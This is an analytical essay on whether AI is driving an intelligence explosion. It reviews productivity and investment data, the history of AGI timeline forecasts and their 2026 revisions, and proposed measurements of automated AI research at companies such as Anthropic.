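Productivity has improved, though not dramatically. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.1%. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an average of 2.1% since 1947,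 so the recent growth is a recovery from a slump. Growth also hasn't risen as AI models have become more capable. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* put it at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025.

Even the recovery may have little to do with AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the years through 2025 with 2013–2019. Annual growth in labour was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the later period, while output growth barely changed. New technology could explain this, but it could also have happened because companies kept too many staff through the pandemic downturn and later let their hours fall. CSIS favours caution because capital growth also slowed, which is hard to explain if machines were replacing people on a large scale.

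The strongest sign is labour's falling share of income. The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. Nordhaus uses the same reasoning. If σ were exactly 1, cheaper capital would leave the shares unchanged, so a shift towards capital suggests that σ is above 1.

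But "surefire" is too strong. The shift was already under way in the 2000s, long before firms had AI agents, and Nordhaus warned that nobody understood its causes well and that part of it might come from housing or errors in the data. The shift is also still slow. Capital's share is now about 47%, and at the 0.42 points a year that Nordhaus measured for this part of the economy, it would reach 80% around 2105, close to the date he projected with eleven fewer years of data.

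Wage growth and the decline in computing prices have not accelerated either. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter. Computing prices have fallen more slowly since 2023 than they did between 1980 and 2006.

### Spending, revenue and adoption

AI has changed investment figures the most. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Because these companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match, Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies' managers expect. In their model, the investment planned through 2027 makes sense if the AI sector's productivity rises about 2.7-fold. They then allow a 50% chance of another jump of that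 size in each of two years. If both jumps happened, productivity would rise by a further factor of about seven.

This method measures what managers expect, and they can be wrong. Even with spending on this scale, information equipment has only regained the share of the stock of business equipment that it had in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, but total energy use is not.

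Revenue is harder to establish. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Sherwood puts the 2024 figure at $6 billion. Later figures come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion a year, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

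If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals a little over 0.1% of world output, and less than a fifth of what the five big technology companies plan to invest this year. Not all of this revenue is new output, since some customers will have stopped paying for other software or services. But if their combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass 10% of world output in about four years, so its present size is weak evidence about the next decade.

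AI adoption is growing more slowly than AI revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census question whose wording had not changed. McKinsey's survey from the same month found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

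How much people use AI matters as much as how many people use it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that Americans used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in 5.7% of their working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily. If AI had made people 25% more productive in those hours, total output would have been about 1.4% higher. Spread over several years, a gain of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

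### More code, not much more software

Programming should show larger effects, since programmers adopted AI early and the models are unusually good at it. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The rule that the slowest task limits the whole can explain the gap between activity and releases, because someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to users. The downloads are more troubling for anyone who expects rapid growth, because they suggest that much of the extra software was of little value to others. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since people have limited time to try new programs and a company may save a lot of money with an internal tool that no one downloads.

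The result makes counts of AI-written code look even less reliable as a measure of progress. It doesn't show how much AI helps AI research, where a laboratory can use new code without first finding customers for it.

### Small effects or late ones

Economists disagree about why the effects on the whole economy are so weak. Fortune (2026) reported both views in February. Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the seven largest technology companies. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thought the take-off was already visible. New figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. CSIS's objection applies here too, because output can hold steady on fewer hours without better technology. Five months later, Brynjolfsson's lab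 still rated productivity growth as neutral.

Slok's figures appear to show that AI is less transformative than its test scores suggest. The coding study supports this view, since it found a large gain in the measured task but a much smaller one in the finished product.

Alternatively, the gains may be late. Factories began to use electric power in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors in place of one central engine. Similarly, computer prices fell for decades before American productivity growth sped up in the 1990s. Measured productivity can dip at first, because companies pay for retraining and reorganisation straight away and get the benefits later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Slok says AI may or may not follow one.

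For the economy as a whole, the evidence fits the view that AI's benefits are delayed at least as well as the view that AI is less useful than hoped. People used AI in so few of their working hours in 2025 that even a very useful version would have had little visible effect. Delay is a less convincing explanation in software, where developers adopted AI early and the extra code has still led to few extra downloads. A delay also does not imply that explosive growth will follow. Electricity and computers raised productivity growth for a decade or so, and then it slowed again.

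National accounts would also be slow to show an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. Statisticians value a company's in-house research mainly at what it costs. If a laboratory made ten times as many discoveries with the same staff and chips, measured output would not rise until the company sold better products or bought so many more chips and power stations that investment jumped. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with American productivity growth at its post-war average.

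## Have forecasts of the date moved closer?

Most long-running forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier since 2016, and several jumped by years in November 2026, but the earliest forecasts were badly wrong. Forecasters can revise a date within days of seeing new evidence, while economic statistics take years to show a change.

### The first missed dates

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music of real aesthetic value. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Simon also expected machines to handle every kind of problem the human mind can, but he gave no date.

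I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30, and that an explosion would follow once it could design a better machine. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In his article on the ultraintelligent machine, he thought one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without the machines he predicted. Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

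Muehlhauser (2016) traced the early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy and thinks later writers exaggerate the hype. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

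### Always twenty years away?

Critics often say that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that found most forecasts fell 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. But the data were thin. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of one collection of individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The pattern may therefore mainly reflect who publishes forecasts.

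The first survey of experts, in 1972, doesn't fit the pattern well either. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group was right, since the 50 years ended in 2022 without human-level AI.

The results of later surveys depended heavily on who took part. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, nearly half of 60 participants at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected AGI before 2030. In 2016, 80 fellows of the main American AI association answered a question about superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, and by most definitions they were right, since that period ended in March 2026. A quarter said it would never come.

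### What AI researchers have said since 2016

Following one survey over time avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of all four rounds. The table uses its dates except for the 2022 round, where it uses 2060 from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) instead of Portfolio's 2059.

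| Survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date researchers named moved 19 years earlier. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. If researchers had always named a date the same number of years ahead, their 2024 answer would have been 2069.

The samples are large but not representative. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,714 answered this question. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers date from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, so they don't reflect developments of the past two years.

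The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each set of three and how to combine the curves. If someone gives a 10% chance in ten years, 20% in twenty and 40% in fifty, the date at which the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

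The wording of the question affects the forecast date far more. AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation could be automated. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later, and in 2024 it was 56 years later, with an even chance of full automation by 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference.

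A third answer from the 2024 survey is also inconsistent with the others. The median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, 12 years after the median date for machines to do everything better than people. How the answers to one question change over time is more informative than any single date.

### Different questions, different dates

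Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asks when a single AI system will be able to pass four tests. To count as "weakly general", the system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. In July 2026 the median date from about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028, later than it had been in 2025. Leading models could probably pass some of these tests already, so the date may depend partly on when somebody runs all four on one system. The forecast could therefore move later even while AI improves.

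The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050.

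The Forecasting Research Institute often asks people to predict what its panel will later say, which can mislead readers. Its *Introducing LEAP* originally seemed to report a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say this scenario best matched events. An expert could give that answer while being certain that the panel would be split.

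| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
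| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

Each of these events is a level of AI ability, not a singularity, and progress could speed up or slow down after AI reaches it. Differing definitions explain only some of the gaps between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is close to the institute's definition of AGI, and gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the difference from the institute's forecast is a real disagreement, and part may be timing, since the institute's panel answered half a year earlier.

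### AI 2027 and the revisions of November 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By November, Kokotajlo had moved his own date later, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

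The dates soon began to move back toward the present. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

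Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week to METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from the report that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the milestone in the first row of the table, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

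They support the new date with several simple extrapolations. The trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude leads give late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and METR considers the staff reports very weak, so the agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks.

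The group also kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves less weight because it comes from the most extreme few per cent of the model's runs, and a mismatch this large may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Other forecasters also moved their dates closer. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and that his colleague Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have revised their dates months earlier, because the companies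 had already described their internal pace.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same test scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he finds that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. That would give little reason to move a forecast date by three years. Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

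### How the forecasters have done

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of superintelligence, and most of the recent ones were too low. AI Digest surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 about the year ahead. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

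Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from several groups, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
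| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

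He scored the forecasts in October, before their deadlines, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. That makes underestimates look more common than they may turn out to be. Most of these measures also concern mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

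The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest one source of the errors. In spring 2026, when the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The same panel did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling about every two and a half to three years from 2027 onward. The experts apparently expected a sharp slowdown, though there was no sign of one in the measurements.

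AI 2027, by contrast, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The results varied widely by measure. Second Thoughts reports that, by the group's own estimate, the productivity gain from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level but later exceeded it. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had predicted for the leading company. Naam adds that the length of internal research tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

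The group read METR's report as showing that AI's contribution to research went from far behind the scenario in early 2026 to five months ahead of it in November. Some of that reversal may come from a change in how people measured that contribution, but it still shows how quickly a forecast can look wrong and then right. Kokotajlo's dates also moved years later and then back again in about the same period, so any one of them is a poor guide on its own.

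### What a change of opinion adds

Most of the November revisions respond to a single report, so treating them as further support for METR's estimate counts the same evidence twice. The forecasters also may not be fully independent of each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the nonprofits that warn of existential risks from AI a small world, and gives the example that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member.

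A change of mind does carry new information when it comes from someone who has seen evidence that others can't. That was the case for most of METR's team, who saw Anthropic's internal data. Employees of AI companies also know more than outsiders, and they expect more from AI. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

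Better information may explain these gaps, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, and employees gain if investors believe them. On Todd's scoring, company leaders have recently been more accurate than superforecasters, which is a reason to take insiders seriously about the next year or two of test scores. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating, because no forecast of that can be checked yet.

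## Which measurements could settle the question?

If AI research is starting to sustain its own acceleration, certain measurements should show it, but few of them are public. Tadepalli says there is no agreed way to measure automated AI research, and each leading company publishes different statistics on it. Economic figures would show an acceleration too late to help much, so the evidence has to come from measurements of the research itself.

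### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. No leading company keeps these inputs fixed, so anyone testing for such an acceleration has to work out how much the growth in inputs contributes to it.

Imagine a company that doubles its staff and compute every year and also doubles the efficiency of its software every year. AI then begins to help with the research. Let s be the strength of the feedback loop, which sustains itself if s is above 1. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, the doubling time after t years is

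T = (1 − s) + s · 2^(−t) years

The table gives this in months. In its second row AI contributes nothing, but staff and compute start to grow fourfold a year.

| Case | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| No help from AI, inputs grow faster | 12 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6 |
| s = 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6 |
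| s = 0.8 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| s = 1.2 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.2 | infinite efficiency after 2.6 years | – |

After one year, a company that merely hires staff and buys compute faster has almost the same doubling time as one with a feedback loop of strength 0.8. Telling them apart would require figures for staff and compute. Loops too weak to sustain themselves also shorten the doubling time for several years before it levels off. At a strength of 0.8, the doubling time falls by 40% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, while at 1.2 it falls by 60% in the first year and 75% in the second.

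A single fall in the doubling time, like the one in 2024, is therefore weak evidence. The decisive sign would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking while compute and staff grow no faster than before. Real data would be messier than the table, because the loop gets stronger or weaker as AI and the remaining research problems change.

### Efficiency and ability

The most direct test is for a company to train models of several sizes with its methods from each of the past five years, and record how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. If progress is a self-sustaining loop, the time it takes to halve that compute should keep falling at every model size. If returns are diminishing, that time should stay constant or lengthen, and some gains might appear only in the largest models.

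Tadepalli found that this rate was the largest unknown in his model. Gundlach and colleagues ran a public version of the test with at most 10^18 FLOP per model. A company could use far more compute, since training five models with 10^23 FLOP each would take about 0.1% of the compute used for Grok 4. Anthropic already has much of the historical data, as METR has seen its records of past efficiency gains. Outsiders can retrain models only with methods that companies have published.

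Another approach subtracts the effect of compute from gains on an index, but a modest error in estimating that effect can change the answer a lot. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that fivefold growth in compute adds about 10.5 ECI points. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points in one year and 21 in the next, with fivefold growth in compute each year. The gain from other causes then triples, from 3.5 to 10.5 points. If fivefold growth in compute adds only 8 points, the gain from other causes roughly doubles, from 6 to 13.

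The measurements also need to account for staff growth. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up. Hiring could make progress speed up only if the hiring itself became faster. A company would need to check whether progress from causes other than compute had outpaced the growth in staff.

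### The time between equal gains

A simpler method is to record the dates of successive gains of equal size. With steady growth in staff and compute, the time between gains should keep shrinking if the loop sustains itself, and level off or lengthen if returns diminish. Release dates are a poor guide because a company may use a model for months before selling it. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees.

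Even with good dates, the test takes time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, so a two-week error in one date could hide the difference. The sixth takes only 2.4 months, but it ends more than a year and a half after the first began.

The gains also have to be equal in size, but points on an index may not represent equal gains. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

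The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores are too low, the 1.9-fold estimate is too high.

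### Taking the tools away

To measure how much its models help researchers, a company could randomly give some research teams the newest internal model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team had improved efficiency after a few months. Each team would need its own compute budget, so that faster teams could not take chips from slower ones.

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for the loop to sustain itself is 15% more research productivity per ECI point. If the two models are five points apart, meeting that threshold means that teams with the newer model should achieve at least twice as much as teams with the older one. At the 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent models, they should achieve about 1.5 times as much. A moderately large trial could probably distinguish a twofold gain from a 1.5-fold gain.

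METR's second trial with outside developers ran into trouble because those who valued AI most avoided working without it. A company running its own trial would have more control over which tools its staff use, and could give some teams an older model and others a newer one. But teams share results, so those with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the newer one, and the trial would underestimate the newer model's effect. The trial should also count results rather than the time each task takes. Brinsa quotes a researcher who told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas.

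No company is known to have run a trial that gives some teams an older model, and doing so would slow those teams down. Surveys and records of everyday use are cheaper. METR notes that usage records cover many more kinds of task, but people choose when to use AI, so its effect is hard to separate from their choices.

### The share of research done without people

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August, grades work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it.

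An intelligence explosion requires the share of research left to people to keep shrinking, so if AI's share stalled well short of 100%, that would count against a self-sustaining loop. A growing AI share can't prove that such a loop exists, because AI could do all of the research without progress accelerating if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

AI's share of tasks also depends on which tasks people count. If AI makes simple experiments almost effortless, a laboratory will run many more of them, and AI's share will rise even if people still do all the difficult work. Weighting a fixed list of tasks by the time people once spent on them would reduce this problem. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky.

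The table summarises what each measurement should show.

| Measurement | If the loop sustains itself | If returns diminish | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that old and new methods need for the same score, at several scales | Halving time keeps falling at every scale | Halving time stays constant or lengthens, with some gains only at large scale | AI companies; outsiders for published methods |
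| Growth in ability after removing the effects of compute and staff | The rest keeps growing faster | The rest grows steadily or slows | Scores are partly public; staff and compute figures are mostly private |
| Research output when AI tools are withheld at random | Each ECI point adds at least 15% | Each ECI point adds less than 15% | Only AI companies could run the trial |
| Share of research tasks done without people | People's share keeps shrinking and progress keeps speeding up | People's share stalls, or shrinks without a lasting acceleration | AI companies |
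| Time between equal gains, with steady growth in inputs | Gaps keep shrinking | Gaps level off or lengthen | AI companies; outsiders see only released models |

### Slowdowns and pauses

A slowdown in compute growth would be close to a natural experiment. Epoch AI expects one around 2027 unless developers add chips faster. If efficiency gains kept accelerating after compute growth slowed, more compute could not explain the acceleration. If efficiency gains slowed too, that would suggest the loop could not sustain itself.

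But companies would react to a slowdown. They could move chips from training to experiments or to running more AI systems that do research. Their staff might look for methods that work well in small training runs, which would keep efficiency rising for a while without any help from AI. If the slowdown came from a shortage of money, hiring would probably slow too.

The pauses of 2026 are less informative. OpenAI said in September that it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A pause that stops all research delays progress by the length of the pause, whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. To reveal the effect of AI, a company would have to stop using its best models for research while staff and experiments carried on as usual.

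Anthropic's new two-week wait before using a frontier model in its own research comes closer to this, because the same teams will work with the old model and then the new one. But at 14 ECI points a year, models improve by only about half a point in two weeks, while a single score can be wrong by about three points, so the company would have to track smaller results, such as weekly efficiency gains. Staff could also save work for the new model, which would exaggerate its effect.

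### Proposals for publishing more

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and publish. The biggest gaps in the public data are how fast efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances. The spending figures would separate staff, data, experiments and the cost of running AI models for research. With the efficiency and spending figures, outsiders could estimate the returns to research at a real company instead of using estimates from chess programs or image recognition. Knowing AI's share of advances would help them judge how strongly better models feed back into research.

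Anthropic has started to publish some figures and wants other companies to do so regularly. Besides the automation index, it disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. This is a rough count of AI labour, but estimating the speed of research would also require a measure of what each agent achieves. Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July. That figure helps readers judge the company's priorities, but not whether progress is accelerating.

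Outside evaluators could check such figures. Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and co-founder Sam McCandlish described this plan as separate from METR's assessment, according to ETV Bharat.

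Evaluators with continuous access could record gains as they happened and check that a trial of AI tools was fair. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could also publish their findings. They might publish only rates of progress, such as how quickly compute needs halve, since these reveal much less about a company's methods than the underlying records do.

### Anthropic's threshold as a test case

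Anthropic has to use these uncertain measurements to decide whether it has crossed its threshold, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that Anthropic has replaced simpler definitions of its thresholds with more specific ones. Even so, the answer can depend on the baseline. METR's best guesses are that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. On those figures, progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The present pace is therefore twice the old one, but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

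Anthropic addressed the threshold in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds Anthropic less confident in that rating than before, because the models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

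A private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

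In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. That seems fair, because an estimate of 1.97 is too close to two to show that they had not crossed it, though Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high is some evidence that they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

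### Companies own the evidence

METR could see the private estimate only because Anthropic invited it to. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not test them. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the most important parts of the case for further acceleration.

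McCandlish defended the cuts partly on safety grounds, arguing that details which helped other companies go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold overall growth rates, which show how fast a company is moving but not how to copy it.

Tying a measure to a rule also gives a company reasons to prefer one reading of it. Crossing the threshold calls for demanding security precautions, so a company that measures 1.97 has a reason to report it as below two. A company about to sell shares may instead want to show investors how fast it is progressing. A company can act on either motive without being dishonest, because it can choose among several defensible baselines, indexes and models.

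How a single answer is counted can matter in a small survey. METR found in its review of Anthropic's February report that the company had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as negative. Only 16 people were surveyed, so one answer was about 6% of the total. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research, and asked for larger surveys with more detailed answer options.

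A company could reduce these problems by deciding, before it collects the data, which measure and baseline to use and how to treat an uncertain result. For example, it could treat the threshold as crossed whenever the confidence interval includes two. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have met that rule, so nobody would have needed to argue over whether 1.97 counts as two.

### Questions no metric can settle

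Even a clear acceleration inside AI companies might not bring a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly at optimising AI but much more slowly at other valuable work. Efficiency could also accelerate without making models more capable, if their ability had a fixed limit. No single growth rate marks the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow, because that also depends on how well they can use AI to keep up.

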